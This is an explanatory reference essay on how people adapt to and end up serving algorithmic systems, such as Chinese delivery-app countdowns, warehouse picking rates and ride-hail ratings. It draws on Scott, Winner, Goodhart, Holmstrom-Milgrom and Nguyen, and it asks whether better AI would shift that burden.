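# How people come to serve the AI systems meant to serve them

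## What would it mean for people to serve the AI systems built to serve them?

Companies and public bodies use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to assign work, sort applications, deliver services and make decisions about people. They introduce these systems to serve people such as customers, patients, benefit claimants and employees. Labour researchers, critics of technology and some people who study AI safety have described cases where people seem to serve the system instead, by changing how they work, what they write or what they aim at so that it can function. Estimating how common such cases are requires evidence and, before that, definitions of what counts, because people adjust to every tool they use and most of that adjusting does no harm.

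### A courier and a map

Food delivery in China is a useful first case because it employs so many people and because researchers have talked to both riders and customers. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), an article from the state news agency, reports more than 10 million riders. They do platform work, which is paid work that people get through an app or website. A rider's phone shows the order, a route and a countdown. The customer can track the rider on a map and can complain or leave a rating afterwards. Those complaints and ratings affect the rider's pay and future orders.

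Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers. Many customers judged couriers' character by the map. They took a stationary dot as a sign of laziness and a bent route as a detour for another customer's order. The couriers knew this and changed how they rode. One avoided faster shortcuts through areas without phone signal, because the courier would disappear from the customer's screen. Another had started out caring only about speed but learned the importance of "looking normal", which meant keeping the dot moving forward. During a long wait near the drop-off, this courier would move slightly or message the customer early. A third sometimes put the order most likely to alarm a customer ahead of a nearer one.

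These are couriers' own accounts from a small sample, and some couriers did not change their riding at all, so the interviews cannot show how widespread the habit is. Still, it is strange to give up the shortcut, because the map exists to show customers when their food will arrive, and taking the slower road to stay on the map makes the food arrive later. A courier who does this seems to be serving the map rather than the customer.

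### Service relationships and inversion

In a *service relationship*, a tool, system or institution exists to advance the purposes of certain people. These people are its *principals*, meaning the people or bodies on whose behalf an agent, human or machine, should act. *Inversion* happens when a service relationship reverses, so that people adjust to what the system needs and lose the power to change it. A system can need something without having a mind, as a tracking map needs a phone signal or a lock needs a key.

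By this definition, people must both adjust to a system and lose the power to change it for there to be an inversion. Someone who adjusts to a clumsy system but could get it altered next week is only putting up with a nuisance.

A delivery app complicates this definition because it has several principals. It serves the customer, the restaurant, the company that runs it and, in a weaker sense, the rider who finds work through it. One could argue that the app never served the rider, so nothing has reversed and the rider simply has a hard boss who manages by phone. This view is close to the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that what matters is who owns the machine. The definition still holds, but anyone who uses it must name the people who were meant to be served and now serve instead. In the case of the shortcut, they include the customer.

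The boss-by-phone description does fit much of what the app does. *Algorithmic management* is software that wholly or partly does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, listed fifteen uses of it in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. Four give instructions, such as allocating schedules. Seven monitor things ranging from work speed and location to the tone of phone calls. Four evaluate, for example by setting targets or keeping a leaderboard. A simple timer can reorganise a working day as thoroughly as an AI model can, and the OECD notes that these tools need not involve AI.

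### Why adaptation alone proves nothing

Factory workers learned to live by the clock, and assembly-line workers to keep up with the belt. People filling in forms trim facts to fit the boxes. The political scientist James C. Scott describes a much older case in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname, and their neighbours managed without one. States pushed people to take fixed names because they needed them for tax rolls, conscription lists and property registers. When Florence took a census in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where officials seldom came.

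Scott calls what the officials wanted *legibility*, meaning the degree to which people and their activities are in a form that an institution or machine can record and process. The courier stays legible by keeping to streets with good signal. Surnames also make people legible, and few people now feel oppressed by having one. The economist Donald Boudreaux, replying to Scott, pointed out that widely legible information also lets strangers do business over long distances.

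Scott's other example had worse results. French tax assessors needed to know how big a house was, but measuring houses is slow, so they counted windows and doors from outside. The count was a *proxy measure*, a quantity that someone tracks because the real aim is hard to measure. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. Neither they nor the tax officials had wanted dark houses, but by Scott's account the damage to rural health lasted for generations. The treasury could recover its lost revenue by raising the rate per window.

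Delivery times can have the same problem. Meng and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An estimated arrival time begins as a forecast, but once it is also a target for the courier and a promise to the customer, it is a poor measure of how well anyone did the job.

### Three degrees of adaptation

Surnames and bricked-up windows are both adaptations to a record-keeping system, but using one word for both hides an important difference. It helps to separate three degrees of adaptation.

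- *Accommodation*: people change habits. Someone speaks to a voice assistant in short, flat phrases because it mishears ordinary talk. The person still wants the same things and can put the phone down.
- *Subordination*: people lose their say over how they work or deal with an institution. A tenant can report a broken boiler only through a website whose menu has no entry for boilers, and the staff who answer the phone have no means of logging it either.
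- *Change of purpose*: the aim itself shifts to what the system can handle. A helpline opens in order to solve callers' problems, its software counts short calls, and after a while the supervisors praise short calls and sincerely regard them as good service. The political theorist Langdon Winner's name for this adjustment of human ends to the available technical means is *reverse adaptation*.

This scale is for sorting the cases in this reference. Nobody has validated it as a measuring instrument, and careful readers will place some cases differently. Inversion begins with subordination, because accommodation alone leaves people's power where it was. A change of purpose is harder to spot than either, because the people involved may no longer feel any conflict. The courier who gave up the shortcut knew it was faster, but a newer courier, trained from the first day to keep the dot moving, might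 think of that simply as riding well.

### Three things that inversion is not

Learning a tool also takes effort, and tools seldom adapt to the people learning them. In *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily (工人日报), a Suzhou rider advises newcomers to start by getting to know their district, since this saves a great deal of time. That knowledge helps a rider deliver food and would still be useful without the app, whereas knowing which streets hide a rider from the customer's map only helps the rider stay visible on it.

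Inversion differs from replacement because the system still depends on the person, whereas a worker whose job goes to a machine no longer serves anything. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture on his site Pluralistic, Doctorow defines a *centaur* as a person whom a machine assists, such as someone driving a car, and a *reverse centaur* as a person who acts as the body of a machine that directs the work. His example is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the cab follow the driver's eyes and mouth, and the system deducts points for looking the wrong way. The driver, whom Doctorow calls "a peripheral for a van", is there only because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

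NEXT's *Keeping the human in the machine*, a conference organiser's essay that borrows these terms, argues that bad jobs serving AI are a lesser danger than a world where few people have even those jobs. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI replacing people rather than people serving AI, and the two problems need different remedies. Severance pay and retraining don't help a driver who still has the job. Replacement does matter to *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI seizing power. Its proponents distinguish the *explicit alignment* of institutions, which people maintain through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, from *implicit alignment*, which rests on the institutions' need for human labour and thought.

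An AI system also does not need to seek power for people to end up serving it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment summarised in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, uses "loss of control" for the hypothetical case of an AI system that operates beyond anyone's control. This is likelier if the system's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The countdown that times a courier's delivery has no such goals, and its owner can rewrite it. Evidence about couriers is therefore of very little use in judging the danger of a rogue AI, whether high or low. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book, finds his analysis of who controls today's AI strong but criticises him for treating it as proof that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

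The two subjects do meet in the *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps, with little direction at each step. An agent asked to repair a program may search the code, write a fix and run the tests without further help. With the same software, a programmer may be a centaur, who hands the agent the tedious jobs and keeps the interesting ones, or a reverse centaur, who spends the day checking its output at a rate someone else has set.

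### Four tests

If the same software can produce either result, its technical description will not settle which one a given workplace has. Four questions do better:

1. Who bears the cost when the system and the world fail to match?
2. Who can change the system?
3. Who can refuse it, and at what price?
4. Does the original aim still decide what counts as success?

An adjustment is accommodation if it places little burden on people and they can decline it. When the burden falls on people who can neither change the system nor refuse it, they are subordinated to it. If the answer to the last question is "no", the purpose has changed. A recent change to the Chinese delivery apps shows how to apply these questions and that the answers can change.

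Until the summer of 2026, the countdown for delivery riders in China ran from the moment they accepted an order until delivery, including time spent at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) connects this with a culture of running red lights. The time limit did allow for an average wait at lights, as the state broadcaster's news service reported in 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), but on a day when the lights went badly, the rider absorbed the difference between the average and the actual wait. Riders used to be fined for lateness. By October 2025 Meituan, one of the large platforms, had switched in 100 cities to deducting points, which riders could earn back by being punctual, according to the news site iChongqing. Riders could also take risks to avoid being late. Suzhou has some 65,000 to 70,000 riders, and its police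 counted 65,300 traffic violations of all kinds and more than 6,800 accidents among them in the first half of 2026. Since 31 July the app has added time spent at red lights back to the limit at 1,100 of the city's junctions.

Riders could not make that change themselves. They suggested it in an online forum in 2022, and one raised it with Meituan in person in August 2025. The company then ran simulations and found that it lacked live data for many traffic lights, so it had to ask the traffic police. The change launched four years after riders first suggested it. Bad publicity has worked faster. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) recounts that Meituan gave couriers eight minutes of "flexible time" the day after a magazine exposé of their conditions, though this did little to quiet the critics. Government guidelines from April 2026 now call on platforms to hear unions and worker representatives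 when they adjust rules on order allocation, pricing and delivery times, but a hearing falls well short of a veto. Riders do influence the software, but they do so through journalists, officials and the company's goodwill.

In Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI*, Doctorow likes the system that warns him when his car drifts out of lane, and he can switch it off whenever he pleases, but an Amazon driver has no such switch. A Chinese rider may decline an order but not the countdown attached to it. The delivery company Wolt states in *Algorithmic Transparency* that its couriers face no penalty for rejecting offers and that ratings play no part in assigning tasks. If this is accurate, a Wolt courier has less reason to worry about looking idle on a map. Workers' beliefs matter as well as the rules, because a right to refuse is of little use to someone who expects to be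 penalized for using it. Four of the deliverers in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) thought that punctuality scores affected how many orders they received, and such beliefs encouraged deliverers to work faster.

The answer to the question about aims is mixed. At a meeting twenty days after the launch, which the Nanjing outlet Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) covered in *美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降* (2026), a station manager reported that red-light running at the station had fallen 20.9% from the month before. That is only one station and one month, but the change was meant to improve safety. Veteran riders complained, however, that the app credits the wait only if the rider has navigation switched on. Without a planned route, the software cannot distinguish a rider waiting at a red light from one hesitating over a turn. The veterans know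 the routes and rarely open the navigation. Meituan said it was considering voice prompts, which would let them follow the added time without watching the screen. A sociologist at the meeting proposed rewards or penalties to get more riders using the feature, with safe riding tied to the allocation of orders. Under such a scheme, experienced riders would run directions they do not need so that the software could register their stops at red lights.

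## Why do people adapt to the system instead of the other way round?

Much adaptation to systems seems to result from decisions that look sensible to the people who make them, rather than from bad intentions. The sociologist in Suzhou who wanted to reward riders for switching on their navigation was trying to make the streets safer. Nobody involved wants experienced riders to use navigation they don't need.

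Several bodies of work, mostly from before today's AI, offer better explanations. Langdon Winner argued that people adjust their aims to what their tools do well. James C. Scott and the philosopher Luciano Floridi described how officials and engineers simplify the world until their records and machines can handle it. Economists have worked out how people direct their effort when their pay depends on a number. It matters which explanation fits a given case, because more capable AI would weaken some of them but not others.

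### Aims that follow the tools

Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that large technical systems seldom fit the usual picture of tool use, in which someone has an aim, picks a tool that suits it, uses the tool and judges the result by the original aim. This is because hardly anyone takes part in all these steps. Most people either use what the system produces as customers or keep one part of it running as employees, and they have little say in what it is for. Winner defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

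People adapt to the system gradually. Those who work in a system that depends on speed and efficiency learn to value both, and then apply them in other parts of life where there is less reason to. Winner's example is the fashion for speed-reading courses, which treat a book as information to be taken in quickly. Nietzsche, by contrast, advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read. People also come to want particular devices instead of pursuing broader aims. Someone who wants to get around comes to want a car, and then also needs roads and everything else that keeps it moving.

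People then also have to adapt to how they are measured. According to Winner, it was not unusual in the 1970s for American pupils in their last year of school to spend most of their time practising for the College Board's entrance exams. Computers scored these exams from pencil marks in squares, which cannot show how well anyone writes. Although nobody had decided that writing no longer mattered, teachers warned the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing it if the basic tests did not require it.

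Winner also applied the idea to whole organisations. By a "system" he meant a large combination of people and machinery, in which the people still think and make decisions. He gave five patterns in which such an organisation ends up setting the aims that outsiders should be setting for it:

1. Organisations control their markets. A firm can buy up its suppliers, grow large enough to dictate prices, or fix sales years ahead by contract. Winner took this from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whose examples include General Motors.
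2. They control the politics that should regulate them. Standard Oil spent millions fighting laws against pollution.
3. They look for a mission to match their capabilities. After NASA had put astronauts on the Moon, it needed a new reason to keep its people and equipment together, and proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids.
4. They shape the needs they serve. Advertising convinces people that they must have an automatic garage door opener.
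5. They find or create a crisis. When interest in new weapons flagged, the US Department of Defense could always produce intelligence of a "gap" in exactly the area where it wanted to build.

Some organisations encourage demand for what they supply and also warn of a crisis. Langdon Winner's favourite example was the power companies, which spent millions advertising luxury appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

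Some of the patterns support his theory better than others. Firms buy out suppliers and lobby governments because it is profitable, and we hardly need a theory of technology to explain that. NASA and the school exams are stronger evidence, because there the capability came first and people found or changed the purpose afterwards. An office does the same thing on a small scale when it buys licences for an AI system and then asks its staff to think of uses for it.

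One objection is that human needs have always depended on what was available. Nobody longed for a telephone before telephones existed. Winner accepted this, and agreed that someone who wants a garage door opener really wants it. But he argued that the want depends on the company that meets it, and that companies now create wants far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. The second claim is about degree, and he offered no measurement to support it.

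Winner wrote that the five patterns are not universal, and that people do sometimes choose an aim first and a tool second, or mix the two. He hypothesized that reverse adaptation would matter more as large systems came to dominate more of life. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending starts with an aim and how much starts with a tool, but he did not do so. Because he describes systems as having needs, his theory can also be read as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Winner denied that technology runs itself, and he allowed that markets influence which inventions appear. His account is therefore best used to ask, in each case, whether the aim or the capability came first.

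### Simplifying the world until it fits

Reverse adaptation explains how aims drift inside an organisation. It is less helpful in explaining why people outside, such as peasants or benefit claimants, have to rearrange their lives to suit the organisation's records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott traces this to legibility, and his first example is forestry.

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood. They wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. A forest is too complicated to record in full, so they counted only the part that interested them. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, and the number of nails missing at the end gave the count.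 Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. With the resulting tables and some tests in the field, a forester could closely estimate how much timber a whole forest held and would yield.

Up to this point the foresters had simplified only their records. But the tables worked best for trees of one kind and one age, so the foresters began to grow forests of that kind. They cleared the underbrush and planted Norway spruce in straight rows. The trees were easier to count, crews with little training could look after them, and the new forests produced more usable wood. The local peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had got from the old mixed woods.

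The foresters' own losses took about a century to become obvious. The second generation of spruce grew worse than the first, which had apparently been living off soil that the old forest had built up. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters then tried to put back some of what they had removed. They hung boxes for birds that had once nested in hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies.

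Scott finds the same sequence in land records. A *cadastral map* shows plots of land and who owns them, so that the state can tax the owners. Many villages had more complicated arrangements, in which several groups held different rights to the same land. Where the law backed the map, villagers had to give up those arrangements. In colonial India, a new land settlement made the people who paid tax on land its full owners, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to use it. The map harmed them only because their access to land came to depend on what it showed.

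Forestry is a poor guide to how people respond, because people can resist and trees can't. Some people only pretend to adapt. Russian peasants told officials that they had consolidated their land into single farms, as a reform required, but kept ploughing their old scattered strips. Scott doesn't think simplification is bad in itself, since states need to count people to organise poor relief or public health. He argues that the great disasters of state planning, such as the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms, required three other conditions: an excessive faith in rational planning, an authoritarian government that would impose the plan, and a society too weak to resist it. He adds that large companies impose uniformity just as states do, but for companies it has to be profitable.

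Engineers have a more practical reason to simplify the world, since their machines would otherwise fail. In robotics, an *envelope* is the space that a robot can reach. Floridi's *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) used *enveloping* to mean reshaping surroundings so that machines of limited ability can work in them. For example, it would be very hard to build a robot that washes up at a sink as a person does, so engineers built the dishwasher, a box in which jets of water are enough. Floridi argued that people had been doing this to the wider world for decades without fully realising it. He thought driverless vehicles were managing better because their surroundings had become more suitable for them, and that machine intelligence had little to do with it.

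Dishwasher owners have to stack the plates to suit the machine, which does them no harm. Adapting is harder when the envelope, the environment arranged to suit the machine, includes people, such as a city's couriers or an office's clerks, because engineers then need to make their behaviour regular too. Floridi warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them", since this may be the best or only way to make them work. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2020) still expected the environment to adapt to AI more than AI to the environment. Both texts were written when AI was much less capable than it is now. In 2011 he could describe the robot companions of the day as having the intelligence of a toaster.

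### A repair that nobody has reason to pay for

Even when an institution knows that its system fits people badly and how to repair it, it may have no reason to do so. For example, a benefits agency might have an online form that handles irregular earnings badly and would cost 2 million to repair (all figures here are invented). Working around the fault takes each of 500,000 claimants time worth 6, or 3 million in total. The agency bears only 0.2 million of that, perhaps by compensating the few claimants who complain.

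| | Everyone together | The agency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair | 2 million | 2 million |
| Loss that the repair prevents | 3 million | 0.2 million |
| Result of repairing | gain of 1 million | loss of 1.8 million |

The repair is worth making, but an agency that looks only at its own budget won't make it. A repair that costs F is worthwhile whenever F is less than L, the total loss the fault causes for everyone. An institution that bears a share s of that loss has a reason to pay for the repair only when F is less than s × L, so faults go unrepaired when F falls between s × L and L. Here s is about 7%, so that range runs from about 7% of the total loss to all of it.

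Counting losses over several years changes the agency's incentive less than one might expect. If the same losses recur every year, the public as a whole would recover the cost of the repair within eight months, but the agency would need ten years, longer than many budgets or managers last.

The claimants have little reason to press for a repair either. Each loses 6, and would lose far more by campaigning or suing. A claimant can learn the workaround today without permission, but changing the form requires the agency's agreement. It therefore makes sense for each claimant to adapt, and once most have, fewer complain and the fault becomes harder for the agency to see.

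Not every misfit deserves repair. If the work cost 4 million, putting up with the form would be cheaper overall, although one might still object that the burden falls on the people least able to bear it. The example also assumes that the agency considers only its own costs, but public bodies have legal duties, and some of their staff care about claimants. Publicity can also quickly raise the institution's share of the loss, which may be why Meituan acted faster after a magazine exposé than after riders' suggestions.

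### What the score leaves out

Institutions do change their systems when their own figures look bad, so a great deal depends on how reliable those figures are. Goodhart's law, which applied to the couriers' delivery times, comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader conclusion about social statistics. The more weight decisions put on an indicator, the more people are tempted to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The work itself can therefore get worse, as well as the measure of it.

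A call centre, again with invented figures, shows both. A clerk who takes 6 calls an hour and solves 90% of the callers' problems solves 5.4 problems an hour. The company then starts rewarding clerks for the number of calls they take. The same clerk now hurries through 9 calls an hour, which raises the score by 50%, but solves only half of the callers' problems. That makes 4.5 problems solved an hour, a sixth fewer than before.

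To solve as many problems as before at the faster pace, the clerk would have to succeed in 60% of calls. The company counts only calls, so it can't tell whether that happens. The slower clerk left 0.6 problems an hour unsolved and the faster one leaves 4.5. If those callers ring again, their second calls also count, so the score may rise even as the service gets worse. Picking rates, which count the items a warehouse worker collects per hour, carry the same risk if nobody counts damage or injuries.

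Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this happens even when nobody cheats and the measure is accurate. Earlier economic models usually gave the worker one task, so that stronger incentives simply produced more work. The two economists gave the worker several tasks that compete for the same attention. In the simplest case, a clerk divides attention between speed, t₁, and solving problems, t₂. The effort costs the clerk C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total. The company can measure speed but not solved problems, so it pays

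pay = fixed wage + α × measured speed

where α is the rate of the bonus. If the clerk moves a minute of attention from problems to speed, the total effort stays the same and the pay goes up by α. A clerk who cares only about money will therefore keep moving minutes until there are none left to move. If α is zero, neglecting the callers brings no gain, and the clerk may as well divide the time as the company asks.

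In the full model, the employer chooses bonus rates for all the measured signals so as to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here B(t) is the benefit of the work to the employer, t and α are now lists of efforts and bonus rates, and C(t) is again what the effort costs the worker. The last term is the cost of risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, r, and with the noise in the measurements, Σ. The employer also has to allow for the worker choosing whatever efforts pay best at those rates.

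Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for attention. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even where the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They apply this to the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to give up encouraging curiosity and good writing to drill what the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

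This result concerns hypothetical workers who respond to pay in a particular way. A fixed wage is a good contract only if people do a fair amount of the work without a bonus, as many teachers and call-centre clerks do. The economists also point to pay arrangements that fit the theory, such as magazines that pay freelance writers by the word and staff reporters a fixed wage.

The theory suggests a remedy that doesn't require better measurement, which is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A call centre might pay one team a bonus for resetting more passwords and pay another a salary to handle complicated cases. Software that counts everyone's calls in the same way makes this option easy to overlook.

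### Taking the score to heart

The clerk in the economic model knows that callers want their problems solved, and could go back to solving them if the bonus disappeared. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in people who have come to care about the score and so would not go back.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative of Nguyen's who had planned a long European holiday of museums, operas and long dinners with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than music or company.

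Nguyen defines *value capture* in three stages. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Finally, the simplified version takes over their reasoning about what to do. Nguyen's other examples include likes on social media, citation rates, school rankings and grade averages. He thinks people are vulnerable because a crisp number has an advantage over a vague ideal, both when they deliberate alone and when they have to justify themselves to others. A clerk can more easily prove that they took 9 calls in an hour than that they were patient with a frightened caller.

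This can happen even when no one offers a bonus. *The Score*, an episode page from the design podcast 99% Invisible, recounts how Nguyen himself got caught up in the rankings of philosophy journals. Nobody told him to care about them, but everyone around him talked as if they mattered, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant publishing in higher-ranked journals. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession after ten years. He recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity, so capture need not be permanent, although few people can risk what looked at the time like career suicide.

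Nguyen sees a problem with this even if people are content, because working out what one values, and adjusting it in the light of experience, is a central part of governing oneself. Someone who adopts a ready-made measure has handed that work to others and, in his phrase, takes values "off the rack". A step count suits people in general, but the couple on holiday may have valued an evening at the opera more than the steps. But someone who wants to walk more and uses a Fitbit as a reminder has lost nothing, since the number still serves an aim that the person could explain and revise.

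This is a philosophical argument illustrated with well-chosen stories, and it doesn't show how many people adopt a metric as their own standard. But it identifies a change that the economic model leaves out. If a company abolishes its call targets, clerks who were chasing a bonus will probably change their behaviour quickly, while supervisors who have come to believe that a short call is a good call will go on praising short calls.

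### Would better AI do the adapting?

People seem to adapt to systems largely because the software can't process ordinary language. They shorten their sentences for voice menus and fit their circumstances into the boxes on a form. AI models can now read free text and scanned pages and understand speech, so the systems might adapt to people instead.

In some cases, the system has adapted to people. *AI Makes the World More Legible*, a personal newsletter by Bhuvan, describes company filings in India. The stock exchanges adopted XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that software can find it, but many companies still upload scanned images of paper. Extracting data from these scans used to be hard. AI models that interpret images have made it trivial, even though the companies never adapted to the format.

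AI can also help the individual. Rodgers, in *AI Can Create Plain Language and Easy Read Versions*, argues that people with disabilities can use AI to ask questions about a difficult document in their own words, request an example or choose a reading level, so that information "bends toward the learner". Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher tested something similar on standard contracts and privacy policies, according to their study's abstract on a blog of the consumer group Public Citizen. Language models older than today's cut the length of contracts by 49% and brought college-level text down to a level that ten-year-olds can read, without losing too much of the essential information. Dave Guarino, who has worked on the delivery of public benefits, remarked that much of government consists of text (quoted on a software developer's blog, Willison 2023). Technology that can do far more with text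 could therefore make a large difference there.

These examples show that AI can handle what people write and what they struggle to read. None of them measures whether institutions then ask less of people. The benefits agency is a useful test because part of its problem is cost. It will repair the form once AI brings the price below 0.2 million, a tenth of the original figure. If AI only halves the price, to 1 million, the agency still has no financial reason to repair the form, even though the public's gain from the repair doubles from 1 million to 2 million.

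Suppose instead that the claimants get an AI assistant that fills in the form for them. Each then loses time worth 1 rather than 6, and the total loss drops to 0.5 million. But fixing the form, at 2 million, now costs more than it would save, so the bad form stays, and anyone without an assistant still loses 6. Simplified contracts have a similar limit, because a reader who understands an unfair term still can't change it.

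AI does even less where an institution leaves something out because it has no use for it. Scott writes that when officials reduce a community to a few facts, it is "not simply a question of capacity" but also of purpose. A seventeenth-century encyclopedia recommended elm leaves as winter fodder for cattle and as a treatment for wounds. The foresters' tables had no column for leaves because the treasury earned nothing from them, and a better way of counting leaves would not have added one. Likewise, a claimant may be able to explain irregular working hours to an AI assistant in ordinary speech, but if the benefit rules allow only "employed" or "unemployed", the software must still choose one. The conversation will be easier than the old form, but the claimant will get the same decision unless someone with authority changes the rules.

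By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, scores should distort work less if employers can measure the neglected task. Software that reads transcripts of calls could estimate whether the clerk solved the problem. If the company paid for solved problems, the clerk who solves 5.4 an hour would earn more than the one who solves 4.5. But whatever the software counts as success becomes the new target, and clerks may learn to coax callers into saying they are satisfied. The company would need an independent check, such as whether callers ring back within a week. It would also have to monitor every call with software, which clerks may like even less than the old target. Nguyen's objection would remain even if the score were very accurate, because clerks would still take their idea of good work from someone else.

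Software that can interpret people as they are also leaves them fewer ways to hide things. The Russian peasants kept their strips because officials could not easily see what was happening in the fields. A person who no longer has to fill in boxes may start to worry about what the software will infer from information the boxes would have left out.

The Suzhou riders have reason to want better software. If the app could tell from a rider's movements alone that the rider had stopped at a red light, it would spare the veterans directions they don't want. Meituan has a motive to build such an app, since it has already promised to credit the wait. But the company could use its current software to give riders a say in how long the countdown should be.

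## How does software manage workers, and how common is it?

The app on a Chinese delivery rider's phone assigns each order and starts a countdown. It records when the rider delivers the order, compares that time with the limit, and adds or deducts points. Much of the software that manages workers runs a similar *control loop*, in which it assigns a task, records what the worker does, compares the record with a target, and issues a reward, a warning or a new target. Human supervisors do all of this too, but they can't check on every worker every few seconds.

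Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), an article from the EU agency that studies working conditions, divides software's control of workers into direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction covers which tasks people do, in what order and by when. Evaluation relies on customers' ratings, completion rates, response times and, on some platforms, records of keystrokes and screens. Discipline ranges from withholding better-paid work to closing a worker's account.

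### A picker's shift

A warehouse picker collects the items for customers' orders. (The figures in this example and the next are invented, and real companies differ in their rules.) The picker logs in to a handheld scanner, which shows an aisle, a shelf and an item, such as a bottle of shampoo. The picker walks to the shelf, scans its barcode and the bottle's, and puts the bottle in a crate. The next item appears on the screen. The software has recorded an item, a place and a time, but nothing about what happened between scans.

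The company calculates two figures from these records. The picking rate is the number of items picked per hour, excluding official breaks, and the target is 100. *Idle time* is the total of all gaps between scans longer than a set limit, here five minutes.

At the end of a 7-hour shift, the picker has collected 650 items, or about 93 an hour. There were three long gaps: 12 minutes to reach a distant toilet and come back, 10 minutes waiting for a forklift to clear an aisle, and 8 minutes showing a new colleague around. The software reports 30 minutes of idle time and a missed target. This counts the same half hour against the picker twice, because the picker met the target rate of 100 items an hour the rest of the time and missed the target only because of the gaps. To make up for them, the picker would have had to collect almost 108 items an hour between gaps.

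What happens next depends on rules managers have chosen. The software might send a warning automatically, or put the picker's name on a list for a supervisor who may have seen the forklift. It might also change the target. Suppose it resets the target every month to the previous month's average. If the slower pickers speed up to reach the target and the others keep their pace, the average rises, and so does the next month's target.

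When the forklift blocks the aisle, the system's record doesn't match what happened, and the picker suffers for it. The company could correct the record by adding an "aisle blocked" button, but the picker would then have to stop and report each delay, and could report only the kinds that have a button, which probably wouldn't include helping a new colleague.

### A driver's offer

Ride-hail drivers have no supervisor nearby, so platforms manage them mostly through offers and ratings. When a passenger requests a ride, the software estimates how long each nearby driver would take to arrive and offers the ride to one of them, a step called *dispatch*. The driver's phone shows the pickup point, the fare and a 15-second countdown.

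The passenger is 12 minutes away and wants a 5-minute ride, so the driver declines. The software offers the ride to another driver and records a refusal. The first driver has now accepted 16 of the day's 20 offers, an *acceptance rate* of 80%. The rate counts all refusals equally, including offers the driver missed because they were watching the road. It affects the driver only if the platform ties something to it, such as first choice of airport trips.

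The driver accepts the next offer, gets stuck behind an accident and receives one star out of five. On this platform a driver's rating is the average of the last 100 trips, and the software deactivates anyone who falls below 4.60, which means the platform closes the account and the offers stop. For a full-time driver, this is much like being fired. This driver's rating was 4.70. Each time a one-star trip replaces a five-star trip in the average, the rating drops by 0.04, so three such trips would bring it down to 4.58, even if the other 97 passengers were happy.

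### Simple rules and machine learning

Most of the software in these two examples needs no AI. The picking rate is calculated by simple division, and idle time and deactivation both depend on comparing a number with a limit. Most leaderboards and points schemes don't need AI either.

*Machine learning*, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is more useful for predictions. A platform may use it to estimate how long a drive will take, and a shop may use it to forecast how many customers will come on a Friday and how many staff it needs. It is also the usual way to recognise things in images, such as a driver's drooping eyelids. A company can use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check from a call transcript whether the clerk was polite. One product may combine several of these methods, for example by predicting a travel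 time with machine learning and then applying a simple rule that penalises drivers who exceed it.

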